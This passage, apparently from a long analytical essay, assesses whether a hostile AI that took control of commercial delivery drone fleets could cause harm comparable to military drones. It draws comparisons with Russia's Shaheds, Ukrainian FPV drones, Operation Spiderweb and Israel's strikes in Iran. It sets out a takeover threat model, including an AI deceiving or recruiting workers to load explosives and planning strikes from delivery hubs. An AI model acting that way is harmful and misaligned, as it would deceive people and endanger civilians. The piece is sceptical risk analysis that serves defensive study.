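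$$860 \times 2.27 \text{ kg} \approx 1{,}950 \text{ kg}$$

This is about one day's share of Russia's November total. If the drones did not come back, the campaign would be over.

The estimate for Wing is rougher. Wing puts 18 aircraft in each nest, and the FAA allows up to 24. Walmart had drones flying from 66 stores in May 2026. If every one of those stores had a full Wing nest, they would have held roughly 1,200 to 1,600 aircraft in total. Some of the stores use Zipline instead, but Wing also has nests at other sites and has opened more since. Wing is authorised to have up to 368 nests, which would hold about 8,800 aircraft at 24 each.

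Zipline's sites vary greatly in size. Its chief technology officer told Scientific American that the company had expected 30 to 40 drones to be enough for a 16-kilometre radius but found that it needed many more. By contrast, four aircraft near Cleveland deliver about 20 prescriptions a week for a hospital group.

### Where the drones can go

The service radius keeps a whole fleet from reaching the same target. A Shahed can fly at least 1,000 kilometres, so Russia can launch from many places and send all its drones to one city. Amazon's MK30 works within 12 kilometres of its hub, and the company's hubs are scattered across several states. Perhaps ten drones at a time could reach a building within range of only one hub. Their combined payload would be 23 kilograms, about half the weight of the lightest Shahed warhead.

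Delivery ranges overlap in large metropolitan areas, and Amazon has approval for seven hubs around Dallas and Fort Worth alone. A drone that didn't need to return could fly roughly twice as far. Zipline's aircraft can fly 39 kilometres from one dock to another, so a controller could gradually move them across a connected network. But every drone would need a chain of working docks, and large parts of the country have none.

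A drone also has to return to a hub before its controller can use it again. Russia launches its Shaheds from territory its forces defend, but an Amazon hub is a fenced area beside a warehouse, and a Wing nest stands in a car park. Police could drive to either, and employees could disconnect the chargers. The least plausible assumption in the 91-tonne calculation is that drones would keep returning all day to places where people are trying to stop them.

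### Groceries and the people who load them

Drones commandeered in flight would be carrying whatever customers had just ordered. Sataua lists eggs, ground beef, phone chargers and ink cartridges among the things Walmart's customers buy, and Zipline's deliveries include burrito bowls and cat food.

To do more harm, the drones would need explosives, which are hard to obtain, and arming a drone has in practice taken skilled people as well as materials. Loading is another obstacle because, according to the FAA, ground crews generally load packages by hand. Autoloaders and Zipline's pick-up towers let the aircraft collect packages without landing, but a worker still has to put the order in place.

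An AI could try to deceive or recruit these workers, as Amodei suggests it might do with people in general. That would be more plausible for a few packages than for 25,000. It would also make the drones less important, because an AI with tonnes of explosives and many helpers could use ordinary vehicles. Drones could fly over fences and traffic, which could matter in a small attack, but they wouldn't solve the most difficult part of a large one.

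### Chinese networks and heavy cargo drones

Chinese parcel drones have similar limits. Meituan, a food-delivery company, flies drones carrying up to about 2.5 kilograms along fixed routes to pick-up kiosks, mostly in Shenzhen. It had completed more than 450,000 drone orders by the end of 2024, compared with over 400,000 deliveries by Walmart's partners in one quarter of 2026.

The payload argument is much weaker for heavy cargo drones. Popular Science's *Amazon is one big step closer to delivering packages by drone* mentions an aircraft from the helicopter maker Bell that carries 70 pounds (32 kilograms), about 14 times the MK30's load. The FlyCart 30, from the Chinese manufacturer DJI, carries 30 kilograms, close to the weight of the smallest Shahed warhead, over about 16 kilometres. In 2020 the courier company SF Express tested the FH-98, a pilotless conversion of an old Chinese transport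 biplane. It can carry about 1.5 tonnes, more than the weight of a Kh-22 missile's warhead, for 1,200 kilometres.

| Aircraft | Payload | Loads needed for 57 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon MK30 | 2.27 kg | about 25,000 |
| DJI FlyCart 30 | 30 kg | 1,900 |
| FH-98 | 1,500 kg | 38 |

Weight is no obstacle for the largest aircraft. Heavy cargo drones are the strongest reason to think a civilian fleet could one day rival long-range munitions, but today they are a small part of the delivery business. Many FlyCarts belong to separate owners, who use them for jobs such as carrying supplies up mountains, so they share a manufacturer but are not one company's fleet. An FH-98 needs a runway and flies at about the speed of a Shahed, which Ukraine's defenders now shoot down in large numbers.

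Without explosives, even a large cargo drone hits with limited energy. An FH-98 weighing 5.25 tonnes and flying at 180 kilometres an hour has 6.6 megajoules of kinetic energy, equal to about 1.6 kilograms of TNT, though its fuel could also start a fire. The FAA's national environmental review covers only aircraft that weigh up to 50 kilograms with their package, so American operators would need further review to fly a drone this size under the same programme.

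### Growth planned to 2029

The companies expect their networks to become much larger. Amazon planned to reach nearly 500 American cities and towns by the end of 2026 and has set a goal of 500 million drone deliveries worldwide by the end of the decade. Wing and Walmart plan more than 270 locations in 2027, within reach of 40 million people. Uber, which is investing in Zipline, wants the two companies to make a million drone deliveries a day by the end of 2029.

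A million full P2 loads would weigh about 3,600 tonnes, over 60 times what Russia's drones delivered in November. Again, the number of aircraft is a better guide to how much could be carried at once. Zipline's factory can make 15,000 drones a year. At that rate, it would make 45,000 from 2027 to 2029. If all of them stayed in service, they could carry 163 tonnes in one flight each, nearly three times the November total.

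Collisions would still add little. DroneXL's *Four delivery drones, one table* (2026) lists the P2's maximum speed as 122 kilometres an hour. At that speed, the combined kinetic energy of all 45,000 aircraft would be about the energy released by 180 kilograms of TNT, which a few Shaheds could carry.

These plans may well be delayed. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, predicted in 2013 that drone deliveries could arrive within four or five years, and the service is only now becoming common. Some towns also object to the noise. In October 2026 a town meeting in Westborough, Massachusetts, voted 510 to 13 to ban commercial drone launch pads and drop zones, though the ban still needed the state's approval. But demand can be high where the service exists. On one busy day, a fifth of the homes in one of Zipline's areas ordered something.

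If the networks added more hubs, more of their delivery areas would overlap, so more drones could reach the same place. Machines may also replace the workers who now load each package, and a commandeered network could then keep flying for longer without human help. Its drones would still carry only ordinary goods, such as groceries, unless somebody supplied explosives.

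## Commercial drones converted for war in Ukraine

The armies in Ukraine fight with drones that are much closer to a delivery drone in size and power than the Shahed is. Since 2022 both sides have turned small civilian drones into weapons, many of which carry only a kilogram or two, about as much as Amazon's MK30 delivery drone. Small drones now cause most of the casualties at the front. Unlike the MK30, they carry explosives and have armies to supply and operate them.

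### From hobby shops and farms to the front

Soldiers began with four-rotor camera drones of the kind used by hobbyists and photographers, most commonly the Mavic models made by the Chinese company DJI. Crews used them mainly to find enemy positions and correct artillery fire, and later also to drop small munitions. Islamic State fighters had already dropped munitions from shop-bought drones in the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017. DJI suspended its business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but volunteers and dealers kept buying its drones elsewhere.

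Farm drones could carry more because crop sprayers have to lift a tank of liquid, often weighing 10 kilograms or more. Ukrainian crews flew converted sprayers and similar multi-rotor aircraft as night bombers. Russian soldiers called the aircraft Baba Yaga, after the witch of Slavic folk tales.

FPV drones came from racing. Jakub Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, describes the originals as toys for rich people, who flew them in aerobatic displays and over obstacle courses. Jajcay is a former Slovak army officer who volunteered for six months in 2024 and 2025 on a Ukrainian FPV team. A racing drone is agile but unstable, and it can't really hover or fly slowly. These limits matter less in a weapon that flies only once, as most military FPVs do because they explode when they hit the target.

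Informal volunteer teams did much of the early drone work. According to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Drone Warfare in Ukraine*, which draws on interviews with Ukrainian and Australian specialists, these teams had some success but could not keep up the pace or coordinate well with the artillery.

Purpose-built drones soon outnumbered the conversions, in quantities that hobby shops could not have supplied. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones a year in 2022, and that by 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPVs. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, gives a lower 2025 figure for Ukraine of nearly three million, and puts Russia's output at around two million.

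Many of these drones still contain cheap commercial parts, but their makers build them as weapons. Camera quadcopters are the main exception, and a single Ukrainian brigade can lose tens of them a day. Both armies used converted drones to cover a shortage early in the war, then turned to purpose-built ones once they could make enough. Ukraine's experience therefore gives only limited support to the idea that civilian aircraft can substitute for an arsenal.

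### What the conversions depended on

Both armies already had explosives, and people trained to handle them. Jajcay puts the charge on the most common FPVs at up to 1.5 kilograms. If this is TNT, it releases:

$$1.5 \text{ kg} \times 4.184 \text{ MJ/kg} \approx 6.3 \text{ MJ}$$

That is 21 times the kinetic energy of the moving car in the first section and about 370 times that of a loaded MK30 at cruising speed. The MK30 could lift such a charge, so its small payload is hardly a weakness compared with an FPV's, though it looked like a serious one compared with a Shahed's.

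Supplying explosives on the scale of this war takes an industry. If three million FPVs each carried the full 1.5 kilograms, a year's production would use 4,500 tonnes of explosives. Factories that supply explosives have become targets. In May 2026 Ukrainian drones set fire to a plant in southern Russia that is one of the country's largest producers of chemicals for explosives, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026).

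The drones also needed a lot of people. One of the Australian centre's interviewees guessed that flying skill might account for 20% of the result, and technical work such as planning, radio links and the payload for the rest. Training takes three months on average, and each type of drone requires different skills. At the start of 2026, Ukrainian intelligence counted 80,000 Russian soldiers in drone units and said that Russia planned to have 165,000 by the end of the year (Forces News, 2026). Two million FPVs a year divided among 80,000 soldiers is 25 each, or about one a fortnight. The comparison is crude because the same units also fly reconnaissance drones and bombers, but it suggests how much labour goes into each attack.

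Drone operators have been hard to find. A Ukrainian drone specialist told the Kyiv Independent that a four-month Russian drive to recruit students as operators had reached only 16% of its target.

Crews also used up batteries, motors and cameras quickly. About a quarter of the FPVs that reached Jajcay's team had a fault that kept them from flying, and the team stripped many of these for parts. Crews had to be near their targets, too. Jajcay's operators worked up to 10 kilometres from their drones. They could work this close because their own army held the ground.

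### What happened to one team's drones

Jajcay kept statistics on his team's flights. The most common cause of failure was enemy jamming, in which a transmitter drowns out the radio signals between a drone and its operator.

| Outcome | Share of sorties |
|---|---|
| Hit the intended target and exploded | 43% |
| Lost to enemy jamming | 31% |
| Hit the target but did not explode | about 10% |
| Lost to the Ukrainian side's own jamming | about 3% |
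| Lost to interference from another drone | at least 3% |
| Everything else, such as misses, crashes and dead batteries | up to about 10% |

The last row is simply what remains after adding up the others, and it assumes that Jajcay's categories don't overlap.

The team's drones succeeded on 43% of their flights, which is respectable for a weapon that costs about $500. The rate falls to between 20% and 30% if it includes flights that commanders requested but the team had to refuse because of bad weather, faults or jamming. This means the team turned down roughly three to five of every ten requests. Few of its drones had cameras that worked at night, and winter nights in Ukraine last 14 hours.

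The drones that did fly often added little, because the great majority went to targets that another weapon, usually a mortar or a reusable bomber drone, had already hit. Fewer than one sortie in ten succeeded at something only an FPV drone could have done.

Jajcay describes one team on one part of the front and doesn't say how many sorties the percentages cover. One of the Australian centre's interviewees, replying to the article, argued that a detached team working "here and there" will naturally conclude that drones aren't special, because nobody has built the team into the army's plan of fire. That is a fair explanation of the wasted flights but a weaker answer to the jamming, although another interviewee described how engineers test each new drone's frequencies to reduce that risk.

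### Why unreliable drones cause most of the losses

RUSI's *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, by Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, supports Jajcay's account of FPVs as unreliable. The February 2025 report estimated that 60–80% of Ukrainian FPVs failed to reach their targets. It also found that tactical drones, the small ones troops use near the front, caused 60–70% of Russia's equipment losses.

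These two findings seem to conflict, but a weapon can fail most of the time and still do most of the damage if an army has enough of it. Suppose that Ukraine used up three million FPVs in a year and that a quarter never took off, as in Jajcay's team. With 20–40% of the others reaching their targets:

$$3{,}000{,}000 \times 0.75 \times 0.2 = 450{,}000$$

$$3{,}000{,}000 \times 0.75 \times 0.4 = 900{,}000$$

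Even the lower result is more than 1,200 arrivals a day. The real number would depend on how many drones were used for training or kept in storage, but it would still be very large.

The two findings also cover different aircraft, since the failure rate is for FPVs alone, while the share of losses includes bomber drones, which drop their munitions and return. Drones may also get too much credit for losses because, unlike mortar shells, they film their own attacks. If a shell disables a vehicle and an FPV then burns it out on video, people may credit only the drone.

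### Fibre-optic cable and longer range in 2026

Small drones had become even more important by the spring of 2026. The Kyiv Independent put their share of battlefield casualties at around 80%. A year earlier, Jajcay had considered a claim of 60–70% broadly accurate. In Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026), a Ukrainian tank commander who kept his tank hidden under netting said armoured vehicles would no longer enter an open field.

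These reports describe results but don't give a hit rate to compare with Jajcay's 43%. Each drone may have become more reliable, the armies may have launched more of them, or both. There is good reason to expect fewer losses to jamming, because some FPVs now trail a fibre-optic cable instead of using a radio link, and jammers have no effect on them.

The cable can also snag, and it limits how the drone can turn. The price of a 50-kilometre spool has risen from around $300 to $2,500, while an ordinary radio-controlled FPV can cost as little as $350.

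Drones can also get around jamming by doing more by themselves. The Hornet, an American design that Ukraine uses, costs about $5,000, can carry a 5-kilogram warhead up to 200 kilometres and can attack with only partial human control. In May 2026 a Ukrainian unit published footage of Hornets hunting supply vehicles up to 160 kilometres behind the front. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, lists AI-assisted guidance among the new problems for defenders.

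Small drones can also close roads. In July 2025 the Ukrainian government temporarily barred civilians from stretches of a highway in Donetsk region because of the danger from Russian FPVs, according to the Institute for the Study of War. The following May, mines dropped by Ukrainian drones led to restrictions on part of a highway in the Russian-occupied south. People stop using a highway if they expect an attack, even though a warhead of a few kilograms can't destroy the road.

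### Whether drones are replacing artillery

Jajcay describes an enthusiastic camp, strongest in Silicon Valley, that expects drones to replace artillery altogether. Some military writers compare FPVs to the arrival of the musket. The best evidence for this view is the casualty figures and the results Ukraine reports for its specialist drone branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces. In mid-2025 this branch had about 20,000 people, or 2.2% of the armed forces, and according to published figures it accounted for nearly a third of the Russian soldiers killed on Ukrainian soil. Ukraine's commander-in-chief wants the branch to inflict up to 50,000 Russian casualties a month by the end of 2026.

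Jajcay writes for CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, that drones became so common in Ukraine because shells were scarce. A mortar delivers a similar amount of explosive over a similar distance for about $100 a shell, works at night and in the rain, and has no radio to jam. Jajcay still thinks FPVs are useful against moving vehicles and bunkers, which mortars struggle to hit. Forces News' *Stop the over-reliance on drones to win future battles* reports that Justin Bronk of RUSI has also warned Western armies not to rely heavily on drones, given the problems Ukraine has had with them.

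The two sides are partly answering different questions. The casualty figures show what drones have done for armies short of shells, while Jajcay and Bronk ask what a richer army should buy. High losses from drones don't settle that question, because a country with plenty of ammunition might have inflicted as many with artillery. However, Jajcay's comparison with mortars dates from 2025, and an FPV controlled by cable or a Hornet used far behind the front can do things a mortar can't.

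The Australian centre takes a middle position, which the evidence supports best. It argues that drones make infantry and artillery more effective but don't replace them, and that drones can't hold ground or exercise authority over the people who live there.

If small drones do much of their damage alongside infantry and artillery, a commandeered fleet on its own would do less damage than the casualty figures suggest. This applies less to attacks on civilians, who are much easier to hurt and frighten than dug-in soldiers.

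### Civilians near the front

Short-range drones killed 418 Ukrainian civilians and injured 2,437 in the first half of 2026, up from 218 killed and 1,511 injured in the same months of 2025, according to UN figures in Farge (2026), *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks*. The February death toll in OHCHR's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) was already higher than that of April 2025, a record month at the time, but the injury toll was not. May, June and July then each set a new record for deaths and injuries combined.

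| Month in 2026 | Civilians killed by short-range drones | Civilians injured |
|---|---|---|
| February | 52 | 222 |
| May | 64 | 539 |
| June | 89 | 588 |
| July | 111 | 710 |
| October | 68 | 380 |

The July casualties reported in Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026), which took its figures from the UN's report, were 27% of all civilian casualties that month. EconoTimes reports that 562 people were killed or injured in September.

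The monthly figures from January to October of the year, excluding August, add up to 4,686 civilians killed or injured. The UN had verified 3,030 such casualties for the entire period from February 2022 to April 2025, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia's short-range drone strikes cause over 3,000 civilian casualties in Ukraine* (2025).

The southern city of Kherson has suffered longer than most places, having been on the front line since Ukraine retook it in autumn 2022. *Russia used everything but nuclear weapons against civilians in Ukraine’s Kherson Oblast* (Mukhina, 2026) reports the regional governor's figure of up to 6,500 drone strikes a week, or more than 900 a day. In September 2026, local officials said that Russian attacks of all kinds killed or injured around 20 people a day (ABC News, *'The basement saved me'*, 2026). The UN's verified count is lower, at 254 casualties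 in the region in June, or about eight a day.

Even if drones caused all 20 of those daily casualties, a day with 900 strikes would have only about two casualties per 100 strikes. The fear comes largely from how often the drones appear and from what people know they can do. Many people who fled towns near the front told the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine that they had felt "hunted" while shopping for food, walking the dog or working in the yard. Jan Egeland, who heads the Norwegian Refugee Council, writes in the foreword to *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026) about families in several wars who can't sleep because of the noise overhead. The UN monitors found that the drones also obstruct evacuations and aid deliveries and have left some communities more isolated.

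Russian drones have struck people who were obviously civilians so often that the practice is called a "human safari". FPV pilots can see whom they are about to hit, so poor aim probably doesn't explain many of these attacks. A UN inquiry concluded that the practice amounts to war crimes and crimes against humanity.

This is the strongest evidence that small payloads can terrorise an area, but it is weaker evidence that they can control one, because Ukraine still holds Kherson and 140,000 residents have stayed. Larger munitions remain far deadlier per attack. On 2 November 2026, several bombs hit a school and its shelter in the south-eastern settlement of Komyshuvakha. *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks* (2026), by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, reports that Ukrainian authorities put the death toll at 72. Short-range drones killed 68 civilians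 across the whole country in October.

A local ceasefire around Oleshky, across the river from Kherson, may partly explain why October's toll was lower than July's. While it lasted, the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine recorded no civilian casualties from attacks in Kherson region, though mines continued to hurt people. Russia could stop the harm when it chose to, which is one requirement of a coercive threat.

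### What carries over to a commandeered fleet

An AI controlling a delivery fleet would avoid several of the problems Jajcay's team had. Delivery drones can hover, and they already fly their routes without a pilot at the controls. Software could also take over much of the planning, a large part of the work the Australian centre's interviewees describe. If the drones could navigate with their onboard equipment, they might not need a continuous radio link.

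They would meet far less jamming over an ordinary city than over the front in Donbas. If the 37% of Jajcay's sorties lost to jamming and interference had fared like the rest, the success rate would have been:

$$\frac{43}{100 - 37} \approx 68\%$$

People in an undefended city would also be less prepared than those living near the Ukrainian front, where nets now protect many roads and residents have had years to learn when to stay indoors. A delivery fleet would not need a front line nearby, because its hubs are already among the homes they serve. In all these respects, an undefended city is an easier target than any place Jajcay describes.

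The fleet would be small by the standards of this war, though. Amazon's fleet, roughly estimated earlier at 860 aircraft, equals about two and a half hours of Ukrainian FPV production at three million a year. Reusing the drones would make up for some of the difference, but every flight would need a new charge.

Explosives therefore remain the main obstacle, because software can replace a pilot but not an explosive charge or the people trained to handle it. Even in Jajcay's unit, which had military supplies, the charge hit the target but failed to explode in about one sortie in ten.

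People could mostly avoid unarmed drones by staying indoors. In Kherson, houses and cars offer far less safety because the drones carry charges.

A few armed drones could frighten a city for a day, probably keeping many more people at home than they hurt. Keeping up that fear would take much more explosive. If each of the 6,500 weekly strikes that the governor of Kherson describes used 1.5 kilograms, Russia would need almost ten tonnes a week for that one region, or more than three tonnes with charges a third of the size. Russia's army brings its supplies through territory it controls, whereas a hostile AI would need people to bring explosives to the hubs every week while the police were looking for them.

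## Operation Spiderweb and small drones against valuable targets

Keeping a whole city afraid takes tonnes of explosives a week, but a single attack can need far less if its target is valuable and easy to damage. In Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine used 117 small drones to destroy about a dozen Russian military aircraft, nearly all of them bombers that Russia can no longer build. Each drone carried only about a kilogram more than Amazon's MK30 can. The operation is the strongest counterexample to the idea that a drone's payload determines how much damage it can do.

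### The attack of 1 June 2025

Ukraine's Security Service, the SBU, prepared the operation for about 18 months. According to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, SBU agents smuggled around 150 small drones and 300 explosive charges into Russia. They hid the drones in wooden cabins on cargo lorries, and Russian drivers who apparently knew nothing of the plan took the lorries towards several bomber bases. The agents left the country before the attack. Ukrainska Pravda's *First satellite images of destroyed Russian aircraft at Belaya airbase appear online* (2025) reports that President Volodymyr Zelensky said 117 drones took part, each with a human operator.

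Russia had relied partly on distance to protect these bases. Belaya, in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine, and Olenya, in the Arctic, is about 1,900. Because the drones took off close to their targets, distance gave no protection and the air defences had little time to react. CEPA adds that Ukraine chose small drones partly because Russia had become better at stopping larger long-range ones.

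The plan worked at some bases and failed at others. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) lists five targeted bases and reports that the strike on one of them, Ukrainka, failed because the munitions exploded on the way. At Dyagilevo the drones burned some grass but hit no bombers. At Ivanovo they struck two A-50s, which are large radar aircraft, but at least one had no engines. Liang's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (2025) reports that all the aircraft analysts have confirmed as destroyed were at Belaya and Olenya.

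### How many aircraft the drones hit

Ukraine, Western officials and analysts of satellite images published different totals.

| Who or what supplied the count | Hit or damaged | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's Security Service | 41 | no separate total |
| Ukraine's General Staff | no figure | 12 |
| US officials | up to 20 | around 10 |
| A senior NATO official | 40 | at least 10–13 |
| Satellite images | no clear total | 12–15 |
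| Ukrainian drone footage | up to 23 | no clear total |

Much of the disagreement comes from treating every aircraft that a drone hit as destroyed. The SBU counted 41 aircraft as hit. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia lost 12 aircraft, Ukraine's military claims days after drone strike* (2025) reports that two days after the attack, Ukraine's General Staff listed 12 aircraft as lost, which is close to the other counts of destroyed aircraft. CSIS describes more than 40 aircraft as destroyed in one passage, but the later evidence doesn't support that.

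The American figures come from Reuters' *Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025), and the NATO figures from Meduza's *Ukraine’s ‘Spiderweb’ operation damaged 40 Russian aircraft, destroying at least 10–13* (2025). NATO's estimate of aircraft damaged is twice the American one, but their estimates of aircraft destroyed are nearly the same. NATO's damage total is so close to Ukraine's that it may not be an independent count.

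From satellite images and official statements, Liang counts 12 aircraft destroyed: seven Tu-95MS bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and one An-12 cargo plane. Militarnyi's *Operation Spider’s Web* counts 13 at the same two bases, and The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* counts 15. The best estimate is about 12. The number destroyed is much better established than the number damaged, because a burnt-out bomber is easier to see from orbit than a few holes in a wing.

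Ukraine said it had destroyed 34% of the cruise-missile carriers at Russia's main airfields, but the confirmed losses suggest a lower share. Russia had around 110 Tu-95s and Tu-22M3s at the start of the full-scale war, according to CEPA, and the 11 bombers confirmed lost are a tenth of that. Many of the others could no longer fly by 2025, so Russia lost more than a tenth of its usable bombers.

### What 374 kilograms destroyed

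Each drone reportedly carried just over 3.2 kilograms. If all of this was explosive, the total was:

$$117 \times 3.2 \text{ kg} \approx 374 \text{ kg}$$

The combined payload of the Operation Spiderweb drones weighed less than the warhead of a single Kh-101 cruise missile. It was also less than 1% of the 57 tonnes that Russia's long-range drones may have delivered in November 2026. MK30 delivery drones could carry the same weight in about 165 loads.

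The SBU valued the damage at $7 billion. A source who spoke to the BBC gave a preliminary figure of $2 billion, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025). Even the lower estimate is more than $5 million of damage per kilogram the drones carried. CSIS estimates that each drone cost $600 to $1,000, so all 117 cost less than $120,000, excluding the agents, the lorries and 18 months of work.

Neither valuation is very reliable, because nobody sells these aircraft. The value of the damage also depends heavily on the A-50s, which CSIS values at about $350 million each, and on whether the two at Ivanovo would ever have flown again. Even if the damage was worth only $200 million, it would still be more than 1,500 times what the drones cost.

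A small charge could destroy a bomber because a bomber has a thin metal skin and is full of parts that are hard to repair. These bombers stood in the open, and the fireballs in Ukraine's footage suggest that some had fuel on board. If the charge was TNT, 3.2 kilograms released about 13 megajoules. Jet fuel releases about 43 megajoules per kilogram when it burns, so a third of a kilogram contains as much energy as the charge, and a large bomber can hold tens of tonnes. Most of the energy that destroyed a fuelled aircraft was therefore already inside it. If the same charge had hit the concrete beside the bomber, a repair crew could have filled the hole within hours.

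Russia also cannot replace the bombers it lost, because it no longer makes the Tu-95 or the Tu-22M3, and the factories that supplied their parts were spread across the Soviet Union. A refinery, by contrast, can reopen a few weeks after a fire.

Payload is a poor measure of the harm a drone can do to a target that is costly, fragile, exposed and hard to replace. It is a better guide to the harm drones can do in a long campaign against a city or a power grid, where the attacker has to hit many sturdier targets and hit them again after repairs.

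### The effect on the war

The NATO official said the destroyed aircraft had launched more than 3,000 cruise missiles at Ukraine, so their loss was a military gain. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) cited an official who expected Russia to adapt by using more drones and ballistic missiles. Russia did launch far more drones that year, although its factories were already expanding. Within days of the attack, it was also firing cruise missiles from its surviving bombers.

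Spiderweb was extremely destructive for its size, but it achieved little politically. It came just before a round of peace talks, and CEPA suggests that Ukraine wanted to improve its bargaining position, but the attack did not coerce Moscow into changing its demands. One of the American officials who spoke to Reuters feared that it might even harden them.

### Israel's drones inside Iran

Less than two weeks later, Israel attacked Iran partly with drones it had placed there in advance. The fullest account is by ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom that interviewed ten current and former Israeli intelligence officials. Early on 13 June, about 70 commandos whom Israel had recruited in Iran and neighbouring countries launched drones and missiles at air-defence batteries and ballistic missile launchers. Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, had planned the attack for more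 than a year. It had smuggled in parts for hundreds of quadcopters, according to FDD's *Israel's Mossad Smuggled Drone Parts Ahead of 'Operation Rising Lion'* (2025).

The officials called the commando attacks pivotal because the air force then flew repeated bombing raids without losing a plane. The officials have an obvious interest in praising the operation. Israeli air strikes in 2024 had also already destroyed much of Iran's air defence, so the drones were not the only reason the air force lost no planes.

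The effect on Iran's missiles is easier to see. Iran said on 11 June that it had a plan for an immediate counterstrike with hundreds of ballistic missiles. Instead, it first responded with a little over 100 drones, about six hours after the attack began, and Israel reportedly shot them all down. Parry, Carl and Ganzeveld (2025), in *Iran Update Special Edition*, concluded that same day that Israel's hidden drones had probably disabled many launchers. They add that the killing of several top commanders may also have weakened the response.

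Iran fired ballistic missiles at Israel that evening, so the delay lasted only a few hours. The delay was valuable to Israel because its bombers were already on their way, but it would have been much less useful to an attacker with nothing to send next.

### How far the analogy holds

A commandeered delivery fleet would have the advantage of already being in the country, whereas the SBU and the Mossad both spent months getting their drones into enemy territory. Weight would not be a serious obstacle, since Zipline's P2 can lift more than each Spiderweb drone carried.

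The fleet would still have no explosives. In both operations, a state intelligence service supplied the weapons, and people it had trained brought them in and prepared them.

CEPA argues that Spiderweb succeeded more through planning, creativity and deception than through advanced hardware, and takes this as evidence that humans remain central. That argument is weaker for the takeover scenario, because a very capable AI might also be good at planning and deception. It could also fly every drone itself, whereas Ukraine needed an operator for each one. The truck drivers in both operations apparently didn't know what they were carrying, so some human helpers may not need to be willing.

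Deceiving drivers was only a small part of the work, though. Israel trained its recruits for months and repeatedly tested their loyalty. Every extra person or month gives the police another chance to discover the plan.

A hostile controller of delivery drones would also be limited to targets within range of a delivery hub, whereas Ukraine chose its targets first and then moved the drones to them.

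Both countries also had armed forces that could exploit the damage. Ukraine's army and air defences benefited from every bomber that could no longer launch missiles, and Israel's air force flew through the gap in air defences that the commandos had helped to open. An AI with only a delivery fleet could destroy something valuable, but it would have no troops or warplanes to exploit the loss.

The best argument for the scenario is that an AI might only need to destroy one very valuable target and threaten another, rather than win a war. But the first attack would reveal the method. CSIS's *Relative Superiority in the Drone Age* treats Spiderweb as a special-operations raid. "Relative superiority" is the American admiral William McRaven's term for the advantage a small force can briefly gain over a larger one. Such a force depends heavily on surprise, which is much harder to achieve a second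 time. A threat to repeat the attack would be credible only if the government couldn't ground the fleet or protect the next target first.

### Protection since June 2025

Attacks on parked aircraft are much older than drones. During the Vietnam War, Viet Cong and North Vietnamese teams repeatedly got into American air bases and burned fighters on the ground, which forced commanders to assign thousands of soldiers to guard duty (American University, 2025). Defenders have long responded to such attacks by building shelters, spreading aircraft over more bases and posting more guards, so even a small attack can lead to large expenses.

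After Spiderweb, Russia reportedly moved dozens of bombers to more remote bases, though one former intelligence analyst thought the move might have been routine. Spreading the aircraft out reduces what one attack can destroy but makes large bombing raids harder to organise.

The day after Spiderweb, the head of the US Air Force publicly asked what a similar attack would mean for his own service. *Pentagon Fears Drone Attacks on U.S. and Foreign Bases* (Turse, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, was telling troops that the Pentagon was "hardening every installation on American soil" against sabotage and drones. In October the Pentagon began asking for advice on new protective materials.

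Spiderweb is only one reason for this. Turse also reports that Iranian missiles and drones destroyed American naval facilities in Bahrain on 28 February 2026. This is far worse than the minimal damage described in the earlier account of the attack, which covered only the Shaheds. The missiles may explain the difference, but the attack is weaker evidence that bases can withstand drones than it first seemed.

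According to Trevithick (2026), in *Netting To Shield F-35s At Tyndall AFB From Drone Attacks*, the US Air Force tentatively plans to put simple nets over parked fighters, though its leaders still disagree about how much to invest in physical defences. A net would not stop a cruise missile, but it can keep a small drone from touching the aircraft. A solid roof protects better because an attacker needs a heavier charge to get through it, so payload matters more when the target is covered than when it is exposed.

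Iran has gone further at its Eagle 44 air base, which has underground hangars and taxiway tunnels. It revealed the base in 2023, well before either operation. Satellite images in *Construction Of Iran’s “Eagle 44” Underground Airbase Hasn’t Stopped Despite War* (Ellis-Jones, 2026) show new construction there and cleared wreckage from strikes, so the tunnels have not prevented attacks on the base.

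Aircraft can also be moved out of danger. In September 2026 British police arrested five men with three vans near RAF Fairford, a base from which American bombers had been striking Iran. About a week later the United States flew its dozen B-1 bombers home (Herbst-Bayliss, 2026, *US removes B-1 bombers from UK base amid security concerns*). Iran denied any involvement. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the move a regular rotation and would not tie it directly to the suspected plot (ABC News, 2026, *US removes bombers from UK base after suspected plot*). Prosecutors later charged two men with national security offences (CBS News, *U.K. charges 2 men arrested over alleged Iran-linked terror plot*). The police suspected explosives offences, and drones may have played no part. If the allegations are true, the police stopped the attack by finding the people behind it. A commandeered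 fleet would also need such people if it were to carry explosives.

Power stations and other civilian sites can't be moved out of danger, and the main changes the United States has made to protect them have been legal. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to move ahead with rules that would restrict drone flights over critical infrastructure. That December, Congress allowed trained state and local police to stop drones that pose a threat, a power that only a few federal departments had held. The police power is more useful against a hostile controller, who could ignore a flight ban.

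## Airports closed by drone sightings

Russia's long-range drones, the converted drones at the front and the drones of Operation Spiderweb all did their damage with explosives, which a delivery fleet doesn't carry. But a drone can stop flights at an airport just by being seen. In several of the best-known closures, investigators never established that there was a drone.

### Gatwick in December 2018

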